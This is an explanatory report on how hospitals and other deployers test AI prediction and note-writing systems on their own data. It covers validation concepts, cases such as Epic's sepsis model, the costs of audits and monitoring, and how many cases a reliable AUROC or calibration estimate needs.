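# Who can afford to evaluate AI locally, and the gap for under-resourced deployers

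## What is a local evaluation, and why is the developer's own test not enough?

Hospitals, school districts, banks and councils often use AI systems that somebody else built. A hospital may buy a model that estimates which patients will come back within a month, and a bank may license one that scores loan applicants. The organisation that builds and supplies the system is the developer, and the one that uses it in its own work is the deployer. Developers generally test their systems before release on data from a few places. The deployer's own patients or applicants are rarely in that data, and a system that did well on the developer's test can do worse on them, or occasionally better.

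A local evaluation tests an AI system on the deployer's own population, data, task and way of working. Most tests in published research are of other kinds. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) defines internal validation as testing a model on the same patient population used to build it, for example by holding back some of the records. External validation uses new patients, usually from another place or a later period. An external validation at a Boston teaching hospital is also a local evaluation if that hospital plans to use the model, but it doesn't test how the model performs at a clinic in Montana.

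Even external validation is uncommon. The systematic review *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU* covered 572 studies, and 84 of them included external validation. In 2021 a Stanford team read the documentation of twelve commercial models from Epic Systems, a large US supplier of electronic health records. Only a third of the models had been tested outside the setting where they were trained, according to *Flying in the Dark* (2021), an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI.

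### The steps of a local test

Critical access hospitals are a US category of mostly rural hospitals with at most 25 beds. Suppose one of them discharges 600 patients a year, and a developer offers it a model that estimates each patient's risk of an unplanned return within 30 days of discharge. The hospital plans to have a nurse phone every patient whose estimated risk is above 20%.

The hospital first has to define the outcome. Say 72 of the 600 patients return to this hospital within 30 days, and another 24 go to the regional hospital. The readmission rate is 12% if only returns to this hospital count and 16% if returns to either hospital count, but this hospital's own records include only the 72. It also has to decide whether a planned return for chemotherapy counts. If its definition differs from the developer's, the two sets of results are not comparable.

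The hospital next takes last year's discharges, leaves out the groups the developer excluded, and runs the model using only what each patient's record contained on the day they went home. Information that arrived later, such as final billing codes, would make the model look more accurate than it is. Somebody then has to read a sample of charts to check that the computer has labelled the returns correctly. The number of returns, here 72, limits how precise the results can be.

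Once the hospital has scores and outcomes, it can measure discrimination, which is how well the model ranks patients who returned above patients who did not. The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Pairing each of the 72 patients who returned with each of the 528 who did not gives 38,016 pairs. If the patient who returned has the higher score in about 26,600 of them, the AUROC is 0.70. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1.0. An AUROC of 0.70 would be ordinary for this task. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled five studies of Epic's readmission model and found an AUROC of 0.70, compared with the 0.73 that Epic had reported from one site. The individual results ranged from 0.51, among patients receiving intravenous antibiotics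 at home, to 0.76 at a hospital in Raleigh.

Calibration, unlike the AUROC, measures whether predicted risks match observed rates, so that one in five people with a predicted risk of 20% has the outcome. Van Calster and colleagues call poor calibration the "Achilles heel" of prediction models in use. Suppose the model gives the 600 patients an average risk of 18%. It then predicts 108 returns when only 72 occurred, and the nurse will phone many people whose true risk is below the hospital's 20% line. The AUROC doesn't detect this error because it depends only on how the model ranks patients, and cutting every predicted risk by a third would leave the ranking unchanged. Estimates can also be right on average but too high for high-risk patients and too low for low-risk ones. Statisticians detect this with the calibration slope, which is 1 for a well-calibrated model and below 1 when the estimates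 are too spread out.

The hospital then repeats these measurements for subgroups, by age, sex, ethnicity, language or insurance. A small deployer (one with few specialist staff, little money for testing or few cases) soon has too few patients in a subgroup to measure reliably. If 40 of the 600 patients speak little English, five of those 40 return, and the AI misses three of the five, the cause could be bias or chance.

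All of this uses old records. In a silent trial, the hospital runs the model on live patients but hides the output from the staff who make decisions. This reveals faults that old records conceal, such as a laboratory feed that arrives late or a score that appears after the patient has left. In three months, this hospital would have about 150 discharges and 18 returns, which is enough to find broken data feeds and count the phone calls the nurse would have to make, but far too few to estimate accuracy.

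*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger silent trial. Mass General Brigham, a nine-hospital system in Massachusetts, ran a model that predicts sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) from March to August 2024. It scored every adult patient every 15 minutes and stored the scores where clinicians could not see them. The team analysed 198,494 hospital encounters, confirmed its outcome labels by reading 35 randomly chosen records, and recalculated the model's performance each week.

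That weekly calculation is a short version of the last step, monitoring for drift, which is a change in performance as people, practices, data or the model itself change. Dutta and colleagues detected no drift in six months, but it can be large over years. Van Calster and colleagues cite EuroSCORE, a model of the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery, which researchers checked against 317,292 operations in Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. Over that period, the mortality it predicted rose from 5.6% to 7.6%, while actual mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8%. Its ranking of patients showed no steady decline, so a hospital that monitored only the AUROC would have missed the growing gap between predicted and actual deaths.

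### Why the same model performs differently elsewhere

How much patients vary affects a model's AUROC as much as what the average patient is like. Suppose the readmission model relies heavily on age. The developer's hospital treats people from 20 to 90, and their predicted risks run from 5% to 40%. At the 25-bed hospital, nearly everyone is over 70 and the predicted risks cluster between 18% and 26%, so the model has little basis for distinguishing between patients. The AUROC falls even though nobody has made a mistake. Van Calster and colleagues report this effect in a test of 104 models for cardiovascular disease, whose median AUROC dropped from 0.76 in the development data to 0.64 in new data. More uniform patients accounted for about a third of the drop. The same thing can happen between wards. In *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model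 Performance*, a study within one hospital, 95% of the clinical variables were statistically associated with sepsis in the emergency department, compared with 38% in intensive care.

The base rate, meaning how common the outcome is, changes how useful an alert is even when the model ranks patients equally well. A model might flag 60% of the patients who will be readmitted (its sensitivity) and correctly leave 90% of the others unflagged (its specificity). At a hospital with a 20% readmission rate, for every 1,000 patients it flags 120 who return and 80 who do not, so 60% of its alerts are right. At a hospital with a 5% rate, it flags 30 who return and 95 who do not, so 24% of its alerts are right and a nurse who calls every flagged patient makes about three unnecessary calls for each useful one.

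Hospitals' recording habits affect the data a model receives. Suppose the model adds three percentage points of risk for each chronic condition on file. A patient with six conditions gains 18 points at a large hospital where professional coders list them all, but only 6 at a small hospital where a busy physician enters two. Models can also pick up traces of how a hospital works and use them as if they were medical evidence. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model that looked for hip fractures on X-rays with an AUROC of 0.78. The AUROC fell to 0.67 when researchers compared only patients who were alike in age, sex and similar respects, and to 0.52, close to chance, when they also matched on the scanner and the priority of the order.

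Changing the outcome definition can change a model's measured performance even when the patients stay the same. Dutta and colleagues scored one sepsis model against three standard definitions of sepsis. With the definition common in research, there were 5,832 cases and the AUROC was 0.89. With a version of the federal quality-reporting definition, there were 2,366 cases and the AUROC was 0.94. With the public-health surveillance definition, there were 3,881 cases and the AUROC was 0.85. A buyer who saw only one of these results could not tell how the model would perform under the definition that matters to them.

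Finally, staff act on predictions, and this changes the outcomes. If 100 patients each have a predicted risk of 30% and the nurse's calls prevent 10 of the 30 expected returns, the hospital will observe 20. The model will then appear to overestimate risk by half. If the hospital lowered the scores to correct this, it might stop phoning the patients whom the calls were helping.

### Systems that write text

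A note-writing system drafts the clinician's record from the audio of a consultation. No later event, such as a readmission, shows whether the draft was right, so AUROC and calibration do not directly apply. The errors that matter are omissions, such as a penicillin allergy that the patient mentioned but the note leaves out, and inventions, such as an examination that never took place.

The same steps apply, with some changes. To choose the outcome, the clinic decides what a note must contain and which errors could hurt someone. To collect cases, it records a sample of its own visits, with consent. A clinician then compares each draft with the recording. If 20 facts are missing across 40 visits with ten essential facts each, the omission rate is 5%. The clinician separately counts the notes that contain something nobody said. Subgroups might be patients with strong accents or visits with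 an interpreter. In the silent trial, the system produces drafts that nobody files. Monitoring means repeating the comparison whenever the developer changes the underlying language model, which can happen without any change at the clinic.

Published tests seldom look like this. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* (Bielick, Awwad and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 519 evaluations of language models in health care, of which 5% used real patient data and 0.2% assessed administrative tasks. Medical licensing questions, the more common kind of evidence, measure knowledge, and high marks on them have little bearing on whether a draft leaves out the allergy.

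### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known case of a local test contradicting a developer's figures is Epic's first sepsis model, which the company released in 2018 and hundreds of US hospitals adopted. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019, of which 2,552 (7%) involved sepsis. The model's AUROC was 0.63, well below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. With the alert set at a score of 6, the model flagged 18% of all hospitalisations but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. It identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not already received timely antibiotics.

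Much of the gap came from definitions. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to the moment a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used clinical criteria closer to those of federal agencies and discarded scores that came after clinicians had acted. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition was not the one that matters to a hospital or a patient. Epic disputed the findings. Both AUROCs can be correct because they measure different things, but a hospital that wants early warning needs the one Michigan measured.

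Patel and colleagues report that the same model's results ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across nine hospitals in one network, compared with 0.63 at Michigan.

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a different type of model, and each customer can tune it on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed it through 227,091 encounters at four large health systems, Michigan among them, and calculated the old model's scores on the same patients for comparison. Version 2 did better at every site. Its AUROC ran from 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for version 1, and Epic's own figures for version 2 (0.83 to 0.86) were not inflated. The sites still differed in ways that matter for daily use:

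| Health system | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC | Score that catches 60% of cases | Flagged encounters that had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 5.9% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 7.1% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.7% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 2.2% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

If Michigan had copied Emory's alert threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, perhaps far fewer. Wong and colleagues suggest that the model works better on infections that patients already have on arrival than on those that begin in hospital, and Michigan and Oregon have more hospital-onset infections because they are referral centres for complicated cases. Laboratory routine also mattered, because Epic advises against relying on scores from the first hour if no blood count is available yet, and 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan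 fell in that period, compared with 10% at Emory.

All four systems had tuned the model on their own patients beforehand, so these results don't show how an untuned copy performs. This matters for small hospitals because they have few patients to tune it on. Mass General Brigham, whose silent trial used the same version, trained it on about 250,000 encounters. Its two critical access hospitals together saw 11,215 encounters in the five and a half months of the trial, and would have needed about ten years to collect as many on their own. The model tuned on the larger system's data performed well at these two hospitals, with an AUROC of 0.89, about the same as at the academic centres. However, that figure is based on 102 sepsis cases, and false alerts were a bigger problem there because sepsis was rarer.

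### Models that moved between hospitals and countries

A single product with a troubled history could be a poor guide to models in general. Singh, Mhasawade and Chunara (2022) studied the question more systematically in *Generalizability challenges of mortality risk prediction models*, using 70,126 intensive-care stays from 179 US hospitals in 2014 and 2015. They trained a simple model at one hospital to predict death in hospital from the first day's measurements, then tested it at another. But they made these hospital-to-hospital comparisons only among the ten hospitals with the most stays, at least 1,631 each, so the study offers no direct evidence about very small hospitals.

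Among those ten, models typically ranked patients by risk only slightly less well at a new hospital. The median AUROC there was 0.80, about 0.02 lower than at the training hospital, and in at least a quarter of the comparisons the model did better. Models from the hospital with the most data did much worse, losing a median of 0.09. Calibration suffered more than ranking, with a median slope of 0.85, which means the risk estimates were too extreme. The share of deaths the model failed to flag also differed between a group of Black, Hispanic and Asian patients and all other patients, by 5 to 17 percentage points in the middle half of the comparisons. When the researchers trained models on hospitals pooled into four regions, the losses in ranking and calibration almost disappeared, but the gap between patient groups only narrowed.

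The sharpest failure occurred when models trained in England were tested in Vietnam. *Generalizability assessment of AI models across hospitals* (Yang, Dung and colleagues, 2024) tested models that detect COVID-19 from routine blood tests and vital signs. The models were trained in Oxford, then tested at other English hospital trusts and at two Vietnamese hospitals. Using the measurements that both countries record, the AUROC was between about 0.76 and 0.82 across the English trusts, but 0.58 at the hospital in Ho Chi Minh City and 0.52 in Hanoi, which is close to chance. The Vietnamese hospitals specialised in infectious disease and took the most severe cases. Between 65% and 75% of their patients in the data had COVID-19, compared with 4% to 12% in England. The comparison therefore mixes a change of country with a change in the type of hospital, and the models might also have performed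 poorly at a specialist unit in England.

Local data helped somewhat. When the team retrained the Oxford model on some of the Ho Chi Minh City patients, its AUROC rose to 0.71 there and to 0.65 in Hanoi. A model trained from scratch on the Ho Chi Minh City patients reached 0.66 there. *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* shows a similar pattern for image models, which lost little performance at an unfamiliar English trust but did poorly on data from abroad.

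Some models perform well away from where they were built. Duke University built a sepsis model called Sepsis Watch in North Carolina, and Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, tested it on 205,005 encounters at four community emergency departments in Ohio. The AUROC ranged from 0.91 to 0.96, as good as at Duke. Duke staff took part in the test, together with employees of a company, and they used Duke's definition of sepsis, which removes one common source of trouble. The site-level figures in the preprint, *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch*, are less encouraging. If each department set its alerts so that one in five was right, the model would catch 76% of sepsis cases at the largest department but only 27% at one of the free-standing ones, even though that free-standing department had the highest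 AUROC of the four.

Epic's deterioration index, which warns of patients who may need intensive care or die, has also performed about as well overall as Epic reported. Patel and colleagues found a pooled AUROC of 0.79, compared with Epic's 0.80, though individual results ranged from 0.63 to 0.85. *Validation of prediction models* describes a model of death from heart failure that ranked patients by risk consistently across hospitals and periods, even though the underlying death rate varied substantially between them. The death risks it predicted could therefore have misled a hospital even where its ranking of patients was reliable.

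### What a developer's test can establish

A sound internal validation shows that what a model has learned holds for new patients from the same population. A deployer has no reason to go further with a model that fails this test. A developer can also show that a new version beats the old one on the same patients, and with a large number of patients it can examine subgroups that a small hospital could never study alone.

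Tests at many sites give a range within which a new site's result will probably fall, and the range is often wide. Van Calster and colleagues report on a model of death from COVID-19 that researchers tested on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries. The average AUROC was 0.77, but a new site could expect anything from 0.63 to 0.87. Calibration also varied, and at a new site the model might predict anywhere from about half to four times as many deaths as occurred. A single test can therefore make a model look much better or much worse than it is overall. In *Pitfalls of single-study external validation*, one model of recovery after a type of brain haemorrhage scored anywhere from 0.52 to 0.84, depending on which group of patients the researchers tested it on.

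There is a reasonable case for a small hospital to rely on this evidence instead of its own. Results from thirty similar hospitals would give the 25-bed hospital a better idea of how well the model ranks patients, known as discrimination, than its own 72 readmissions could. That argument is strong if the thirty hospitals really are similar and the developer publishes all the results, including the bad ones. It is weaker for calibration, which Van Calster and colleagues find more vulnerable to changes of place and time. They recommend a local validation before any hospital uses a model. No developer's test can supply the hospital's own readmission rate, the completeness of its records or the number of calls its one nurse would have to make on a Monday morning.

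## What does a local evaluation cost?

Staff time is usually the largest cost of a local evaluation. Few organisations have published what they spent. The most detailed account is a record of hours from one audit at Stanford, and the larger sums quoted are second-hand or cover much more than testing. *Paying for clinical AI* (Natarajan, Stewart and colleagues, 2026) points out that a supplier's invoice leaves out the hospital's own engineering, validation and oversight, which hospitals find hard to add up.

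### What a hospital pays for

Legal and privacy work comes first. The 25-bed hospital needs permission to use its patients' records for a test, and an agreement with any outsider who will see them. The test on past records then takes time from a clinician, an analyst and somebody who knows the record system. Apart from reading charts, their work takes about as long for 600 discharges as for 60,000. For a silent trial, an engineer also has to connect the model to live records, which costs about the same however many patients the trial covers.

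The time needed for expert labelling grows with the number of cases. In *Cutting chart-review time and improving database accuracy in inflammatory bowel disease*, clinicians took a median of 9.4 minutes to extract the study's variables from one patient's record by hand. At that speed, 100 charts take about 16 hours and 600 charts take 94. But a large hospital needs no more charts than a small one to reach the same precision, so its labelling cost per patient is also lower.

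Computing is cheap for a simple readmission model, which runs on an ordinary office computer, but it can be expensive for bigger jobs. KFF Health News' *Health Care AI, Intended To Save Money* reports that a comparison of six early-warning systems at Yale took several days on a supercomputer. Natarajan and colleagues cite one health system where the servers for running AI models locally cost more than $200,000.

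Other costs grow with the number of models. Each new model needs its own outcome definition, test and monitoring, although the hospital can reuse its data connections and some of its code. Monitoring is also the only item the hospital pays for every year.

### Stanford's 115 hours

*Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models* (Lu, Sattler and colleagues, 2022) reports how much time the team spent auditing Epic's End-of-Life Index and Stanford's own model, which both estimate a patient's risk of dying within a year. Clinicians planned to use the models to decide which patients to ask about their wishes for end-of-life care. The team tested both models on the cancer wards and in general hospital medicine, and also tested the Epic model in primary care.

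To avoid waiting a year to see who died, the team asked clinicians whether they would be surprised if a given patient died within a year (two years in primary care). This made the audit much faster, but it measured the models' agreement with clinicians rather than how well the models predicted deaths.

The audit is widely known for taking 115 hours. That figure is the average for one setting. Primary care took 145 hours, the cancer wards 88 and hospital medicine 111, which makes about 344 hours in all. The primary care audit, which covered a single model, breaks down as follows:

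| Task | Hours | What makes it grow |
|---|---|---|
| Working out how many patients to include | 25 | Little |
| Extracting Epic's scores | 1 | Little |
| Ethics review for linking patients to their clinicians | 9 | Little |
| Asking clinicians for their judgements | 25 | Number of clinicians |
| Organising a gift of chocolates to encourage replies | 26 | Number of clinicians |
| Clinicians' answers, and recording them | 9 | Number of patients |
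| Processing and analysing the data | 41 | Little |
| Presenting the results | 1 | Little |
| Surveying the people who would decide | 8 | Little |
| Total | 145 | |

Seventy clinicians spent six hours in total giving judgements on 344 patients, at about a minute per patient. Getting the clinicians to answer took 51 hours. Doubling the number of patients per clinician would therefore have added only about nine hours to the total. A clinic with a tenth of the patients would still have had to do most of the analysis.

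The work was spread over eight to ten months because the people involved had other duties and the team often had to wait for replies. The ethics review took nine hours of work but ran from early December to mid-January.

A small hospital would probably need more hours for the same audit. The extraction took Stanford one hour because it already had a research database with patients' details and visits in a standard format, and employees with the access rights to extract Epic's scores. The total also excludes a silent trial and later monitoring.

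The audit found that Epic's model flagged only 25 of the 68 primary care patients whom clinicians considered at risk. On the cancer wards it flagged 27% of such patients, compared with 89% for Stanford's model, and it flagged none of the 13 in one group of Hispanic men. The comparison somewhat favours Stanford's model, because clinicians could see its flags when they gave their answers. All ten decision makers who answered the survey said that results like these would affect whether they used a model.

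### Duke's $220,000 and the "millions a year"

Some published estimates are much larger. Sendak, Gulamali and Balu (2024), in *Comment on “The Potential Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Health Care Spending”*, put the cost of implementing one model at one institution at nearly $220,000, an estimate that a Duke team first published in 2017. *Machine Learning in Health Care* gives the same sum for developing, validating and integrating a tool that identifies patients at high risk of needing dialysis. That sum includes development, which a hospital does not pay for when it buys a finished model. Neither source gives a separate cost for validation, so the figure can't be used as the price of a test.

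Sendak and colleagues also estimate that repeating the work at all US hospitals would cost nearly $40 million. At $220,000 per hospital, that would cover only about 180 of the country's thousands of hospitals. Either the national figure is far too low or they assume that later sites would cost much less. That assumption would be hard to reconcile with their argument that hospitals customise their record systems so heavily that each one has to redo much of the data work.

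The highest figure comes from Brian Anderson, who leads the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a nonprofit that develops good practice for AI in health care. In Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs*, Anderson recalls a conversation in early 2025 with "one of the best resourced hospitals in the country" and says its AI governance was already costing millions of dollars a year for a handful of models. Anderson declined to name the hospital, and no budget is public. The story also supports CHAI's move from testing AI before purchase to overseeing it afterwards, which Anderson was explaining at the time.

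Still, the sum is believable if governance includes everything a hospital does to keep its AI running. Natarajan and colleagues describe an academic health system that gave a note-writing tool to more than 2,400 clinicians and needed a ten-person team to install it, train people and fix problems. Ten salaries of $100,000 come to $1 million a year. Little of that work is evaluation, though, so "millions" is a poor guide to what a small hospital would pay to test one readmission model.

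### Monitoring

An algorithm at the University of Pennsylvania's health system estimates cancer patients' risk of death and prompts their doctors to discuss treatment and end-of-life wishes. A routine check found that during the COVID-19 pandemic the algorithm had become 7 percentage points worse at predicting who would die. Ravi Parikh, the oncologist who led the study, told KFF Health News that the algorithm had failed to prompt hundreds of conversations that patients needed.

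*Performance drift in a mortality prediction algorithm among patients with cancer* (2022) suggests that the drift came from a drop in laboratory testing during the pandemic, not from the algorithm's code. With less data, the algorithm identified fewer of the high-risk patients, though its calibration and overall ranking of patients did not decline markedly. The AUROC alone could have hidden the problem, as with the heart-surgery model EuroSCORE. Monitoring therefore has to include the number of people the system flags and the number it should have flagged, and somebody has to find out why those numbers change.

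The study did not estimate what this work costs, and few others have. *Hidden labor, monitoring, and exit burdens after hospital operational AI deployment*, a review written with poorer Chinese hospitals in mind, describes how UW Health in Wisconsin uses dashboards and a weekly review, but gives no cost for them. If four people met for an hour every week, that would take 208 hours of staff time a year, nearly twice as much as the average Stanford audit. Large organisations seem to have underestimated the expense. Mayo Clinic's chief AI officer reported that maintenance costs were "far higher" than expected (Diaz, 2026, *Mayo AI chief*).

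### Systems that write text

The best recent figures on generative AI come from a developer, Canvas Medical, which sells an electronic health record with a built-in AI agent called Hyperscribe. The agent listens to a consultation and turns it into entries in the patient's chart. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company tested seven versions of Hyperscribe on 823 cases, most of them real visits.

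For each case, two clinicians separately read the transcript and the patient's history, compared several drafts and wrote a rubric, a weighted list of what a good note for that visit should contain. A language model then scored new drafts against the rubrics. Twenty clinicians spent 919 hours on this over five months. Generating and scoring about 57,000 notes cost roughly $25,000 in computing, or about $3,600 for each version. The companion paper, *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026), assumes a clinician costs $100 an hour. At that rate, the 919 hours come to about $92,000, nearly four times the computing bill. The published costs exclude the engineers' salaries.

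*Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* puts the cost of a clinician's rubric at $29.50. That figure spreads the cost of the clinicians' hours over 3,108 accepted rubrics, but the final set of cases used only 1,646 clinician rubrics. Each rubric used therefore cost about $56, compared with two cents for one written by a language model.

*JHealthBench-L* (2026), which adapted a set of medical test questions for language models to Japan, reports a similar split between the cost of people and machines. Physicians received about 860,000 yen ($5,700 at 150 yen to the dollar) for about 80 hours of writing and reviewing 80 cases. The researchers ran 18 models on the test and paid $60 in fees for the commercial ones. The $60 excludes time on the laboratory's own machines, including about 43 hours of automated grading.

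These prices make a small test of a note-writing system affordable. Suppose a clinic wants to check drafts from 40 of its own visits. If a clinician needs 18 minutes per visit, the median at Canvas, the work takes 12 hours and costs $1,200. Computing adds less than $20, based on Canvas's average of about 44 cents to generate and score a note.

If the developer then changes the underlying model, the clinic has to test again. At Canvas, the median score rose from about 83% to 95% when the company moved to newer models, after three rounds of changes to prompts and software had made almost no difference. A clinic can't assume the next update will also be an improvement. The second test costs less than $20 if the clinic trusts an automated grader to apply the existing rubrics, but it could cost another $1,200 if a clinician has to read all the new drafts.

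Whether automated graders deserve that trust depends on what the deployer wants to find out. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), language models judged pairs of answers that medical specialists had already compared. The models generally agreed with the specialists about which AI system was best, but not about the order of the others, and they tended to exaggerate the differences. GPT-5.5 favoured its own answers so strongly that its rankings correlated negatively with the specialists' (−0.2, where 1 is full agreement). A grader that can identify the best system may be enough for a clinic choosing between products, but the clinic needs a more precise one to tell whether an update has made its notes slightly worse. Graders may do better with a detailed rubric for each case, as at Canvas, but a clinician has probably spent time writing it.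 *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of automated grading, lists insufficient human checking among the method's main risks.

### The same bill at a large and a small hospital

Duke's health system admits about 67,000 inpatients a year. Suppose a system of that size and the 25-bed hospital, with its 600 discharges, both test the readmission model. Each spends 115 hours, the Stanford average, on a test with past records. Assume that each also needs 100 hours to set up a silent trial and four hours a month for monitoring, and that an hour costs $100.

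| Item | Cost in the first year | Per patient, 67,000 patients | Per patient, 600 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test on past records | $11,500 | $0.17 | $19 |
| Silent trial | $10,000 | $0.15 | $17 |
| Monitoring | $4,800 | $0.07 | $8 |
| Total | $26,300 | $0.39 | $44 |

The small hospital pays about 112 times as much per patient for the same work. If 12% of patients return at both places and the nurses' calls prevent one in ten of those returns, the large system prevents about 800 returns a year and the small hospital about seven. The evaluation then costs $33 per prevented return at the large system and about $3,700 at the small hospital.

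Assuming equal bills is a simplification. A system with several hospitals has more departments to consult and more ways of working to test. But even if it spent ten times as much, it would pay less than $4 a patient. The small hospital might save on meetings, since the people who need to agree may all work near each other. But it might also have to hire a consultant at well over $100 an hour because nobody on its staff can do the analysis.

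Large systems also spend less time per model because they test more of them. Lu and colleagues estimated that repeating their audit would take 75 hours instead of 115, because they would already have the code and know the process. A system that tests twenty models a year spends the extra time only once, while a hospital that tests one every few years may spend it every time, particularly if the person who did the last test has left.

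The small hospital also gets less precise results for its money. It can choose a more modest test instead.

### What AI agents change

Lu and colleagues did their audit in 2021 and 2022, when a person had to write most of the analysis code. AI agents can now write and debug such code, which should lower the cost. Reworking, mainly of code, took 40 of the average 115 hours, and an agent could plausibly save most of those 40.

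The primary care audit gives a rough limit on how much time an agent could save. If an agent had done all the data analysis and sample size work without taking up any staff time, it would have saved 66 of the 145 hours. The other 79 went mostly on the ethics review and on getting judgements from clinicians. An agent could also have drafted the messages to clinicians and drawn up the lists of patients, so the saving might be somewhat larger. It would have done little to shorten the eight to ten months.

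AI can also speed up chart review. In the study of inflammatory bowel disease, AI assistance cut the median time per patient from 9.4 minutes to 3.6. At that rate, 100 charts would take six hours instead of 16. Clinicians still had to check what the AI extracted, and the researchers expect this checking to become the main recurring cost for hospitals that already have the computers. A hospital that skips it may end up evaluating one AI system against data that contains another's errors.

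In the worked example, cutting the test on past records to 75 hours would save the small hospital $4,000, or nearly $7 a patient, and the large system six cents a patient. The small hospital would still pay 112 times as much per patient as the large system. It may matter more that a hospital with no analyst can now attempt the calculation. But someone still has to check whether the agent used billing codes that arrived after the patient went home, because that mistake produces no error message.

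Several items still cost about as much as before. An agent can draft a data agreement, but the hospital and the supplier still have to sign it. The hospital also has to decide whether the agent itself may see patient records, which requires another privacy review if the agent runs on another company's servers. Clinicians have to decide which outcome matters and how many false alarms they will accept. For a silent trial, the hospital needs the record supplier's cooperation and someone authorized to change a live system.

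Experts interviewed by KFF Health News suggested using AI to monitor AI, with a human data specialist watching both. Nigam Shah, chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care and one of the researchers on the 115-hour audit, was doubtful and asked how many more people this would require.

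## How many cases does a reliable local test need?

A small deployer can have the money and staff for a local evaluation and still have too few cases. A credit union that licenses a model to score loan applicants might make 400 loans a year. If 5% of its borrowers default, its statisticians have only 20 defaults to work with, however much it pays them. A bank that makes 20,000 loans a year with the same default rate has 1,000.

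### How precise is an AUROC?

Suppose the model's true AUROC among the credit union's borrowers, the figure it would get from an unlimited number of loans, is 0.75. A test on one year's loans will come out higher or lower by chance. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, gave a formula for the standard error, which is the typical size of this chance difference:

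SE = √{ [ A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²) ] / (n₁ × n₀) }

A is the AUROC, n₁ is the number of borrowers who defaulted and n₀ is the number who repaid. Q₁ is the probability that two randomly chosen defaulters both get a higher risk score than one randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Q₂ is the probability that one randomly chosen defaulter gets a higher score than both of two randomly chosen borrowers who repaid. Q₁ and Q₂ depend mostly on A, and Hanley and McNeil suggest the approximations Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A).

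With an AUROC of 0.75, Q₁ is 0.600 and Q₂ is 0.643. For 20 defaults and 380 repaid loans, the sum in the square brackets is 31.4. Dividing by 7,600 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.064. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, so the credit union's result could plausibly be anything from 0.62 to 0.88. At the bank, the standard error is 0.009 and the interval runs from 0.73 to 0.77. The bank's test is precise enough to show how good its model is, but the credit union's test can't distinguish a poor model from an excellent one.

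The credit union's test is limited by its small number of defaults. Even if it added a million repaid loans to its 20 defaults, the interval would still run from 0.63 to 0.87.

The 25-bed hospital can get a somewhat more precise estimate because readmission is more common than default. With 72 returns among 600 patients and a measured AUROC of 0.70, its interval is 0.63 to 0.77. Epic reports 0.73 for its readmission model, which falls inside that range, so the hospital could not tell whether such a model did worse on its patients than on the developer's. Because halving the standard error takes four times as many cases, getting within 0.05 either way would take about 143 returns, or two years of discharges.

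Detecting a change takes far more data. Hanley and McNeil calculated how many cases a researcher needs for an 80% chance of detecting a given difference in AUROC between two separate groups of patients. Telling an AUROC of 0.80 from one of 0.75 requires 565 people with the outcome and 565 without it in each group. Because about seven of the hospital's patients stay out for every one who returns, it needs fewer returns, roughly 410 per group. It would still need almost six years of data from before a suspected drop and six from after it. Hanley and McNeil meant such calculations to show in advance whether one institution could do a study alone, and whether a joint study would be worth its cost.

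### Why calibration needs more cases

*Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* (Riley, Snell and colleagues, 2024) sets out a method for calculating how many cases an external validation needs. The evaluator starts with the expected event rate, the expected AUROC and the spread of the model's predicted risks, usually taken from the developer's own study, and then decides how wide a confidence interval is acceptable for each performance measure. A free software package calculates the number of cases each measure needs, and the largest of these numbers is the minimum for the test.

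The method's worked example is a British model that predicts whether adults admitted to hospital with COVID-19 will deteriorate, and 43% of them did. One of the measures is net benefit, which weighs the value of acting on correct predictions against the harm of acting on wrong ones.

| Measure | Width of 95% interval | Patients needed | Events needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.1 | 347 | 149 |
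| Observed events divided by predicted events | 0.22 | 423 | 182 |
| Calibration slope | 0.3 | 949 | 408 |
| Net benefit, acting on risks above 10% | 0.2 | 38 | 16 |
| Net benefit, acting on risks above 30% | 0.2 | 407 | 175 |

The calibration slope needs the most cases because it compares predicted and actual risk across the whole range of predictions. It needs even more when patients are similar and their predicted risks are close together, as is often true at a small hospital. The number also depends heavily on the precision wanted. Narrowing the slope's interval from 0.3 to 0.2 raises the requirement from 949 patients to 2,137.

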